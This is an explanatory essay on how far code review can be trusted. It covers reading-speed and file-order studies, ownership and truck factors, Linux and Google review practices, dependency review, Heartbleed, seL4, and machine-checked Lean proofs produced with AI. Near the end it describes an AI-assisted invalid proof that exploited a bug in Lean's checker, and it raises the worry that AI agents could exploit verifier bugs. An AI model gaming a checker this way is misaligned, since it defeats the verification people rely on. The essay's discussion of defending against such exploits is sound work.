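Much of the advice programmers get about reading speed goes back to a study of MeetingPlace, a conferencing system made by Cisco. As CM Crossroads reported, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to the code for ten months ending in May 2006, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The study found, as quoted by the blogger Conley, that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. When they read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Reviewers also became much less effective after about an hour.

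Cisco carried out the study with SmartBear, which sells the review tool the developers used and published the results in its own book. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, stressed in an interview with Dr. Dobb's that this was production code and not an academic exercise. That is an advantage, but nobody assigned the reviewers their reading speeds. A reviewer who finds many defects has to stop and write about them, which lowers the speed. Simple code can be read quickly and probably contains few defects. Either effect would link slower reading to more defects found, even if reading slowly did not help.

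A guide based on the study recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, over 60 to 90 minutes, and says that reviewers who do this will find 70% to 90% of the defects. It's hard to see how the Cisco data could support that percentage, since they include only the defects that reviewers found, not the ones they missed. The developers also didn't keep to the recommended limit, since they covered 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews, an average of 1,280 lines per review.

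The experiments don't establish how fast a careful reader can review code. Fagan's figures, the usual practice at Lucent and the time Hatton allowed all imply a rate of 120 to 150 lines an hour, while the Cisco threshold is about three times as high.

### The first file and the last

Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order. Many reviewers follow that order, and Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews the reviewer started with the file at the top. So if reviewers' attention fades as they work, they will check the files at the bottom least carefully.

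In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. Since fewer comments could simply mean fewer problems, they also ran an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed five files of 44 to 63 lines each, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, they swapped the positions of the two defective files.

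According to a comment in one of the files, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code applied it only to levels 3 and 4. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the mistake. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. Fregnan and colleagues correctly describe this as 64% lower odds, but the detection rate fell by about 41%. The other file was missing one statement, so the program charged British customers double for shipping. 52% of participants found this mistake when the file was first and 43% when it was last, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On average, the first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

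About three quarters of the participants thought the position of the defects had made no difference to them. Programmers in general seem more suspicious of ordering. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers and found that 64% worried that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs. Only 10% considered it the best order.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, also followed the files in 330,343 pull requests from real projects and checked whether each file was later part of a bug fix. This was true of 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The difference is small, and part of it may have nothing to do with attention, because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file. A file can also need fixing later for reasons unrelated to the change that reviewers saw. The experiment by Fregnan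 and colleagues is therefore better evidence that position matters, at least for some defects, but judging by the project data, the effect on the final software may be modest.

Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to a drop of about 60% for ten extra files. Files that received comments were no less likely than others to need a bug fix later. Reviewers may well comment most on the files that are most likely to have bugs, so this doesn't show that the comments were useless.

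### Memory and the size of a change

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that, besides losing attention, reviewers may run out of working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind while doing something else. They cite a 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, in which 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones. People with more working memory were better at finding defects that can be seen only by comparing separate pieces of code. Working memory made little difference for other defects.

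The mismatched widths of Google's advertising IDs are a defect of this kind. Remembering the width is easy with two files on one screen. In a system with thousands of files, nobody can rely on memory, so reviewers need searches, tests or written interfaces. The experiment didn't vary anyone's memory, so people with better memories may also have differed in other ways.

Participants in the same experiment also did better on small changes than on larger, more complex ones. An obvious remedy is to split a large change into parts. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 professional developers and 16 students. The code was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines, and participants first added three small features to become familiar with it. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files,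 which gave one of the enemies a new strategy and also reorganised some existing code. Half of them received the whole change as a single pull request, and the other half received two, one for each purpose. The researchers had planted three defects.

Splitting the change into two pull requests didn't help reviewers find more defects. The 14 participants with a single pull request found 20 defects out of a possible 42, and the 14 with two pull requests found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups took 13 or 14 minutes on average, a rate of more than 400 lines an hour. The group with the split change raised one false alarm, compared with six in the other group. It also suggested more improvements, 19 against seven, but this difference was not statistically significant.

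With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on detection. A hundred lines may also be too few for splitting to matter much, since most reviewers can probably keep track of two purposes in a change of that size. Splitting may also cause reviewers to miss a defect that arises from the combination of two parts, if each part goes to a different reviewer. This experiment couldn't measure that effect.

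### Small programs, planted defects and strangers

The programs in most of these experiments were between 62 and about 250 lines long. That is a realistic size for a single change, and larger than the median change at Google, but far smaller than the systems that such changes belong to. The researchers also made the code self-contained so that participants could understand it without reading anything else. Fregnan and colleagues also removed any connection between the two files with defects. These results don't measure how often a reviewer would notice that a change breaks something in a distant part of the system, and there is little reason to expect the rate to be as high as 53%.

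Planted defects are also unrepresentative. Researchers choose them from lists of common mistakes and run pilot studies to check that people can find them. Braz and colleagues had two security engineers confirm that they could spot both flaws in the 2022 experiment. The defects that cause trouble in mature software have often survived several reviewers and a set of tests, so they are probably harder to find. They are also further apart. Hatton's program had a fault every two or three lines, whereas Lucent's teams typically found about one defect in every 83 lines. A reader who has found nothing for an hour may have less reason to stay alert than one who keeps finding faults.

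Other features of the experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are. Most participants had never seen the code before, and researchers usually wrote it for the experiment to give nobody an advantage. At work, reviewers often know the files already, and Bacchelli and Bird's survey suggests that this improves their feedback. They may also face consequences for missing a defect, whereas the online experiments rewarded a completed review with a five-dollar donation to charity. Many people gave up, and only 150 of the 522 who opened the 2022 security experiment finished it in a usable way. Those who stayed were presumably more conscientious than those who left, which would make reviewers look better than they are.

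Because these biases point in different directions, Hatton's 53% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of defects a reviewer finds at work. Porter and colleagues avoided most of them by studying coworkers as they reviewed code for a real product. But they didn't know how many defects that code contained, so they could report only how many each team found. They planned to count the rest as they turned up in testing and use, but noted that some might never be discovered.

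## Project records: how large projects divide code and review among specialists

Developers on a large project are rarely expected to understand the whole system. They look after different parts, and the version history, which records who changed which file and when, shows how they divide the work. These records cover millions of lines over many years, unlike the short programs in most of the experiments. But nobody assigned the developers to files at random, so if files with one kind of reviewer have fewer defects, the reviewers may not be the reason.

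### Who counts as an author

The person who knows a file best is often the one who created it, but other people may since have rewritten most of it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, scored each developer's authorship of a file with a formula:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number that other people have made. Because of the logarithm, each further change by someone else lowers the score by less than the one before. The weights come from an earlier experiment with professional Java developers. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

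A later paper, *Measuring and Analyzing Code Authorship in 1+118 Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2019), gives an example in which Bob creates a file and then changes it three times, Alice changes it eight times and Carol twice. Bob scores 4.11, Alice 4.03 and Carol 2.82. (The paper prints 4.30 for Bob, apparently an arithmetic error, but the same people count as authors either way.) Bob and Alice are both authors, so if Bob left, Alice could probably maintain the file. If both left, Carol or a newcomer would have to work out much of it from the code.

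The formula counts edits, which are only a rough guide to how well someone understands the code. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 159 developers in ten projects about who maintained particular files, then compared the answers with the formula's scores. In the open-source projects the hit ratio was 62%, and simpler methods, such as counting each person's changes, did about as well. Developers also forget code over time, and one told the researchers that even the original author has to approach old enough code with "essentially fresh eyes".

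### How many people a project can lose

A project's truck factor is the number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or resign, before the project was in serious trouble. People worried about such losses before there was a formula for the truck factor. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a fictional announcement of the death of Guido van Rossum, creator of the programming language Python. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

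Avelino and colleagues estimated a project's truck factor by repeatedly removing the author with the most files until fewer than half of the files had an author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed. Among 133 popular projects on GitHub, 34% had a truck factor of one and 31% had a truck factor of two. So in about two thirds of the projects, losing one or two people would have left most files without an author. Linux had the highest truck factor, 57, not counting its drivers.

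The result depends heavily on which files one counts. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, has thousands of installation recipes written by volunteers. Its truck factor was 250 with the recipes and two without them.

The researchers also asked the projects' developers and got usable replies from 62 projects. Where the reply was clear, developers of 84% of projects at least partly agreed with the list of main authors, but only 53% at least partly agreed that losing those people would cause trouble. Most who disagreed thought somebody else could take over. This had already happened in two projects. Homebrew-cask had coped well, and a developer credited its thorough documentation and the people ready to teach newcomers the rules. In the other project, some problems had gone unsolved for a long time before a new maintainer volunteered.

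These cases count against a strong reading of Naur's claim that a program dies when its original team breaks up. They fit a weaker reading, since homebrew-cask still had people who could pass on what they knew. A low truck factor is better evidence that few people know the code than that the project will soon collapse.

### Who knows the Linux kernel

By June 2018 the kernel's recorded history included 15,873 developers, and 26% of them were authors of at least one file by the formula above. Half of these authors had three files or fewer, while about 2% had more than 100. Avelino and colleagues found that the ten most prolific authors accounted for 43% of the files in 2005 but only 14% in 2018, an average of about 1.4% each.

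The researchers divided the kernel into six subsystems, including drivers, networking and file systems. In 2018, 76% of authors had files in only one subsystem, and the share was at least 71% in all 66 releases they studied. Jones's model would predict that authors became more specialized over the 13 years, but this measure could easily miss that change. Drivers make up almost half of the kernel's files, so an author could go from writing many kinds of driver to writing one kind and still count as a specialist in the same subsystem.

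The main exception was the core of the kernel, which includes memory management and the scheduler (the code that decides which program runs next). Only 17% of its authors worked only on the core. A change there can have effects almost anywhere, so the people who work on it need to know about other parts too.

Only 27% of the kernel's files had more than one author. Each of the other 73% would have no author left if one particular person left, although 57 people would have to leave before half of the kernel outside the drivers had no author. A system can therefore have a high truck factor even when most of its files have only one author.

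### The kernel's tree of maintainers

The Linux kernel's developers organise review as a tree. A programmer sends a change to the maintainers of the files it affects. Since 2009 a file called MAINTAINERS has listed each subsystem with its files and the people responsible for them, and a script uses it to look up the right names. A maintainer reads the change, tests it if possible and adds it to a separate copy of the code. Subsystem maintainers collect the accepted changes, review them a final time and pass them up to Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel and still runs it. Every weekday the project also merges the maintainers' copies into a trial version called linux-next. Problems inevitably turn up, and maintainers have to fix those that affect their own parts.

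*On the Scalability of Linux Kernel Maintainers' Work* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites a maintainer who received 487 changes in two weeks. Maintainers higher up the hierarchy can't read all these changes as carefully as the first maintainer should have, so they have to trust the people below them.

Kernel developers had worried that the maintainers would be overwhelmed as the code grew. Zhou and colleagues tested this with records from 2009 to 2016 for seven parts of the kernel. For each maintainer and month, they counted the files in that person's care, the changes to those files and the people who made them. If several maintainers shared a file, the researchers divided its work equally among those maintainers. For example, a maintainer who shared one file with one colleague and a second file with two colleagues was counted as having 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a file.

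The average workload did not grow, and in some parts of the kernel it fell, because the number of maintainers rose faster than the number of changes or contributors. The sound code, for example, had 19 maintainers at first and 58 later. This is good evidence that a large project can divide more checking among more people without giving each of them more to do.

The averages hide how unevenly the work was divided. Among driver maintainers, the average was 4.9 changes a month but the median was 0.4, and about 10% handled 80% of the work. Those few could have become busier while the average stayed flat, because new maintainers who do very little bring the average down. The counts also don't measure how carefully anyone read the changes.

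Giving new maintainers files of their own seems to add more capacity than having them share existing ones. Zhou and colleagues estimated that when n maintainers share the same files, each handles about 1/√n as much as a sole maintainer would. Together they handle n × 1/√n = √n times as much, so two people do the work of 1.4 and four do the work of two. This is a statistical relationship, and it could have other explanations. The project may assign extra maintainers to files that are unusually hard to look after, or the list of maintainers may include people who are no longer active.

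Projects can also relieve maintainers by letting more people add changes to the code. Traditionally, each subsystem's maintainers did this themselves. Under the multiple-committer model, a larger group of trusted developers can do it, though someone still has to read each change. Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Scaling open source communities*, studied the model in i915, the kernel's driver for Intel graphics chips, and found that it significantly reduced the maintainers' burden and left room for more committers. They recommend it for overloaded subsystems that have trustworthy candidates, provided there is enough testing before changes go in, strict review, and tools that reduce errors.

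### Three approvals at Google

Google divides code review into three approvals, according to its own book on software engineering. Another engineer must first agree that the code is understandable and does what its author says. An owner of the directory must agree that the change belongs there. Someone with "readability" in the programming language, a status that engineers earn through training, must agree that the code follows the company's style and good practice for that language.

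One person usually gives all the approvals a change still needs. An author who owns the directory and has readability in the language needs only one other engineer's approval, and any engineer can give it. So when experts change their own code, the only reviewer may know it less well than they do.

Google keeps the approvals separate so that review can scale. A teammate can go through the details over several days. Then an owner only has to decide whether the change suits that part of the codebase and whether the team will be able to maintain it. The owner doesn't have to concentrate on every line, so an owner's approval is weaker evidence than it might seem that a specialist has checked the code.

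Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a similar rule. According to its *Code Reviews*, a programmer must get a positive review from an owner of every directory their change modifies. A change to both the network code and the graphics code will normally have a reviewer for each, and neither reviewer has to understand the other's code.

Sadowski and colleagues estimated from the review tool's logs that Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code in late 2016. For 25,000 developers, that is 80,000 hours a week. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, they could have read 12 million lines a week, not far short of the 15 million that Google's programmers changed in a typical week in 2014. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, the average excludes people with incomplete data, and the logs don't record how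 fast anyone read. Still, the reading was manageable for the company as a whole, as long as people wrote the code at human speed.

### Does it help to know the code?

Dividing code among specialists makes sense only if people who know a part check it better than people who don't. Most of the evidence from project records concerns the people who write the code. *Don’t Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined the binaries, or compiled files, that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7. A minor contributor was someone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a binary. Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures, both before and after release.

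The relationship between minor contributors and failures was very strong before release. Wilson (2011), in a review also titled *Don't Touch My Code!*, reproduces the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the binaries by number of minor contributors gave the same order as ranking them by number of failures. For failures before release, the correlations were 0.86 for Vista and 0.93 for Windows 7. After release they were 0.70 and 0.25. The Windows 7 figure was low partly because many of its binaries had no reported failures yet.

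It's hard to tell from this whether unfamiliarity caused the failures. The total number of contributors correlated with failures about as strongly as the number of minor contributors did, so having many people work on a binary may matter more than how little each of them did. Bird and colleagues did find that the relationship remained after they controlled for known influences on quality. But the failures may instead have led to the minor contributions, since a component with many problems may attract outsiders who come to fix them.

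Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, partly ruled this out. They studied Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows, and ignored bug fixes when measuring who had contributed to a file. Files and directories with weaker ownership still tended to need more bug fixes, and the results were very similar when they counted every change. An earlier study of open-source projects had cast doubt on the link, but Greiler and colleagues point out that it applied the same 5% threshold to single files, which have far fewer contributors than a Windows binary. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, found a link in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, though its strength varied.

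Counting only the developers who write code leaves out many who know it from reviewing it. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016) describes a study of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack, in which 67% to 86% of the developers had written no changes to a given module but had helped review it. Modules were more likely to have defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Sadowski and colleagues note that a 2015 study at Microsoft by Amiangshu Bosu and colleagues found that reviewers who already knew the code gave more useful comments.

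Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied what reviewers caught and missed in Chromium OS, an operating system with more than 41 million lines of code. They searched the comments on about 400,000 reviews for security terms, checked the results by hand, and identified 516 reviews that had caught a vulnerability. They also traced known vulnerabilities back to the changes that introduced them, and identified 374 reviews that had missed one. Because they collected the two groups separately, the figures don't give an overall detection rate, but they do allow a comparison between the groups.

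| Type of vulnerability | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (the result depends on which of two operations happens first) | 73 | 10 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Letting users do things they shouldn't be allowed to do | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

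Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch a vulnerability if a few lines are enough to reveal it, and to miss it if they would have to run the code or understand much more of it. The way the researchers collected the data probably exaggerates the contrast. The data can include a harmless call to a dangerous function as a caught vulnerability if a reviewer objected to it, but never as a missed one if nobody did. Still, the pattern agrees with what Baum and colleagues found about working memory.

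The best predictor of a missed vulnerability was the number of directories that the change touched. Reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability if they had taken part in a larger share of the file's previous reviews, but less likely if they had done more reviews in total. Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers who had done more reviews may have been tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to find security flaws. Busy reviewers may also have received the hardest changes. Neither the number of reviewers nor the share of the file a developer had written made a statistically significant difference.

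None of these studies assigned reviewers to code at random, and the one that compared caught and missed defects covers a single project. But their results mostly match what programmers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird, and there is an obvious reason why familiarity should help. Knowing the particular code probably improves review, though it is much less clear by how much.

### An illustration: four specialists and forty defects

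Suppose a system has four equal parts, each requiring a different specialism and containing ten defects. A reviewer finds 53% of the defects in their own specialism, as individuals did in Hatton's experiment, and 10% of those elsewhere. The 10% is invented for illustration.

A single specialist who reads the whole system finds 5.3 defects in the familiar part and one in each of the other three parts, or about 8 of the 40. If four specialists, one from each field, read everything, a defect goes undetected only if the specialist in its field and the other three all miss it. Assuming they work independently, the chance of this is 0.47 × 0.9³, or 34%, so together they find about 26 of the 40.

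The same arithmetic gives the results of other arrangements:

| Reviewers | Number of times the team reads the whole system | Defects found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist reads everything | 1 | 8 |
| Four specialists from different fields each read their own part | 1 | 21 |
| Four specialists from the same field all read everything | 4 | 20 |
| Four specialists from different fields all read everything | 4 | 26 |
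| Two specialists from each field read only their own part | 2 | 31 |

On these assumptions, who reads each part matters more than how much the team reads. Four specialists who stay within their own fields find slightly more than four experts in one field who read everything, while doing a quarter of the reading. Adding a second specialist in each field is a better use of time than having everyone read code they don't understand. The advantage would shrink if the two rates, 53% and 10%, were closer together, and would disappear if reviewers did equally well everywhere.

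In the example, though, every defect falls within one specialism. The mismatch between 64-bit advertising IDs and a 32-bit reporting routine spans two parts. Suppose a reviewer must notice one fact in each part to find the defect, with a 53% chance in the part they specialize in and a 10% chance in any other. A specialist in either part then has a 5.3% chance of noticing both facts, and each of the other two specialists has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one of the four finds the defect is about 12% if they all read everything, and zero if each reads only their own part.

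Dividing review among specialists therefore works best for defects within a specialism and worst for defects between specialisms. Projects have ways to compensate. Two specialists can find a defect between their specialisms by talking to each other, even if neither would have found it alone. Some people know more than one part, like the 24% of kernel authors with files in at least two subsystems. Trial versions such as linux-next combine the parts, but they expose only the conflicts that stop the code from building or show up when somebody runs it.

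### Code from outside the organisation

In the illustration, somebody reads every part. Most software also relies on code written by outsiders, called dependencies, and often nobody at the organisation using it reads that code. Avelino and colleagues cite a survey from a 2014 Java conference in which nearly two thirds of senior IT professionals had applications where half the code came from third parties.

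In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) tried to find out how often someone reviews a package's code before it is published. They took the 1,000 most downloaded packages from each of four public registries, for Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, and examined up to ten recent updates of each package. Their program traced the changed lines in an update back to the project's history on GitHub and looked for evidence that someone other than the author had reviewed them. It could analyse about 25,000 updates, 74% of the total.

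Only 9.0% of the packages had updates in which every traceable line had been reviewed, while 29.7% had no reviewed lines among those that could be traced. The median update had evidence of review for 27.2% of its changed lines, and this figure ranged from 5.9% in the JavaScript registry to 52.7% in the Python registry. Many packages have only a few maintainers, who review what outsiders send them but not one another's changes.

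These figures could be too low, because the researchers would have missed any reviews done outside the tools they checked. The JavaScript result is especially uncertain because developers often write in one language and publish a machine-translated version, which the program couldn't trace. But the definition of review was generous. About 40% of the changes classed as reviewed counted only because someone other than the author had merged or committed them, which doesn't show that this person read the code. A fifth of the updates contained files that were not in the project's public repository. Most of these files were probably harmless, such as machine-generated code, but Imtiaz and Williams left them out of the calculation because they couldn't tell whether anyone had reviewed their sources.

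An organisation could review each update itself before accepting it, as security advice now recommends. Imtiaz and Williams doubt that this is practical, because a project can have hundreds of dependencies, including indirect ones, many of which change often. Developers commonly accept updates automatically, and attackers have exploited this, for example by publishing a malicious update to ua-parser-js, a JavaScript package that large software companies used.

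If an application had 200 dependencies like those in the sample, about 18 would have a full record of review for their recent updates, and about 59 would have no record of review. A company could run all of these dependencies even if it had an excellent specialist for every part of its own code.

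## Individual cases: a defect that passed review, and systems proved correct by machine

Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, is probably the best-known defect to pass code review. It let strangers read passwords and encryption keys from web servers' memory. The defect was in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web relied on for encryption. The companies that ran those servers used OpenSSL as a dependency and mostly trusted its developers to have checked it.

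### A missing check in OpenSSL

OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets one computer check that the computer at the other end of an encrypted connection is still there. The first computer sends a short message with a number giving its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check that number against the amount of data that had arrived. If a message contained 5 bytes but its stated length was 60,000, the server returned the 5 bytes followed by the next 59,995 bytes of its own memory, whatever they contained. The fix added the missing check and made the code ignore any message whose stated length was too large.

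The published standard for the heartbeat required this check, and Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, had helped to write the standard. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed the change, missed the problem and added the code on 31 December 2011. The project released it in March 2012. A Google engineer and a team at the security company Codenomicon later found the defect independently, and the project published a fix on 7 April 2014. By then about half a million web servers were vulnerable.

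The imaginary expert who never misjudges code would have caught this defect. The number and the copying were in the same short function, so neither reading time nor distant interactions can explain the miss. But real reviewers are bad at noticing when a check is missing. In the Chromium OS records that Paul and colleagues studied, reviewers caught 9 failures to check input and missed 72.

The size of the system mattered indirectly, because so few people maintained it. OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up a fund for similar neglected projects and agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

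### Are all bugs shallow?

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds. Many people took Heartbleed as a refutation, because the faulty code had been public for more than two years.

In a longer, more careful version of the law, Raymond wrote that with enough testers and fellow developers, almost every problem will be characterised quickly and somebody will find the fix obvious. This describes bugs that people notice when they use the software. Heartbleed went unnoticed because, in normal use, computers send the correct length and get the correct reply. Once somebody had noticed it, the bug was shallow in Raymond's sense, and the fix was ready within a week.

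Robert Glass called Linus's law a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), more than ten years before Heartbleed became public. He objected partly that the law lacked evidence and partly that research showed quickly diminishing returns from adding reviewers. He put the useful number of reviewers at between two and four. The Lucent experiment, where teams of four found no more defects than pairs, supports him. The formula for independent readers gives more support to Raymond. Ten people who each had a 21% chance of noticing a missing check would have about a 90% chance between them, although the tenth would add only 2.5 percentage points.

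Project records provide some evidence for the law. In 2020 Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson compared the share of changes that fixed bugs in popular and less popular projects from the same organisations. At Google, this share was 27% higher in the popular projects. Amit and Feitelson doubt that Google writes worse code for its most popular projects, so they take the difference to mean that more people find more bugs. It could also mean that popular software is used in more ways and so has more ways to fail.

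The Heartbleed code had only one reviewer on record, so the bug is weak evidence against the idea that many careful readers would find most bugs, but much stronger evidence against assuming that public code has many careful readers. Discussing the major open-source flaws of 2014, Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said the eyeballs "weren't really looking". In the xz case of 2024, a trusted maintainer of a widely used compression library turned out to have planted a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that run the library.

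### seL4: a proof in place of readers

For some programs, a formal proof can replace most of the reading. The classic example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel that handles only basics such as memory, scheduling and messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced their proof in 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. Linux has about 3,500 times as much code.

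Klein and colleagues proved that the C code can do only what an abstract specification allows. The specification sets out what each operation may do but not how. It doesn't allow the kernel to crash, write past the end of a buffer or get stuck in an endless loop, so the C code can't do any of those things. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. Testing had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the work on the proof exposed another 144.

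The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into methods and tools that other projects could reuse. At the same rate, a proof for Linux would take about 70,000 person-years.

Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler translated the C correctly, that the assembly and start-up code were correct, and that the hardware behaved as its makers described. In 2013 Klein and two colleagues extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer depends on the compiler, but it still depends on the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a design flaw in most modern processors that can leak secrets between programs through small differences in timing, which the theorem doesn't cover.

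A reader also has to judge whether the specification describes the kernel that people want. The proof removed the need to check how the kernel works, but the abstract specification was itself about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

In mathematics, the statement to be proved can be much shorter. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude. The release included a four-page note but no paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The proof was source code in Lean, a language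 in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

The code was about 17 million lines long. At Fagan's pace, one person would need 129 years to read it. Yet within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

Their confidence rested on four checks. First, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis before this proof existed. Second, dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is identical to Mathlib's statement. Fourth, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

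Because of the last check, the proof's length doesn't make it less reliable. A proof checker is a fairly small program that applies fixed rules of logic, without relying on an understanding of the argument or trust in its author. It applies those rules to step ten million exactly as it does to step one, which no human reviewer could do. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to follow a proof that somebody has supplied. The check also covers interactions between distant parts, since each step has to name the earlier results it uses and the checker confirms that they fit.

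The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions added. On 25 November, Claude, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed the rewritten proof too, and six checkers accepted it.

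People can be sure that a proof is correct without understanding it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, released two days after the announcement, was 265 pages long and still took thirteen steps as given. The shorter proof should help people learn the ideas, but nobody needed it to know that the hypothesis is true. This fits Naur's distinction between a text and the theory that explains it, since the proof is complete and correct but people are still building the theory.

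### What people still have to trust

This method moves all the trust to the checker and the statement, so those have to be right.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's proof checker accepted the disproof, although it was invalid. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a programming mistake that could make the checker accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated mistake. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving a report that isolated the problem.

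Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, took this as a sign that independent checkers are of little use. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared them to a spare car, towed on a trailer, that also fails to start when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later de Moura gave a partial answer, reporting that a search with a specialised AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's checker and that nanoda had caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore seem to help, but if an AI system is searching for an invalid proof that two checkers both accept, the chance that they fail together is higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

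A better remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. If ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, the proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a false theorem. It doesn't rule out mistakes in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner had AI translate the checker into a second language with a different compiler. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

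Mistakes in the statement are harder to rule out, because a proof checker can't test whether the statement matches what people meant. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A hasty programmer might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and the statement would then be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once, but some statements depend on a lot of code. The formal statement of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. When the post appeared in November 2026, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

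### A whole operating system in 102 days

Until recently, proofs about software were rare because people had to write them by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). Formal proofs in mathematics had the same problem. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

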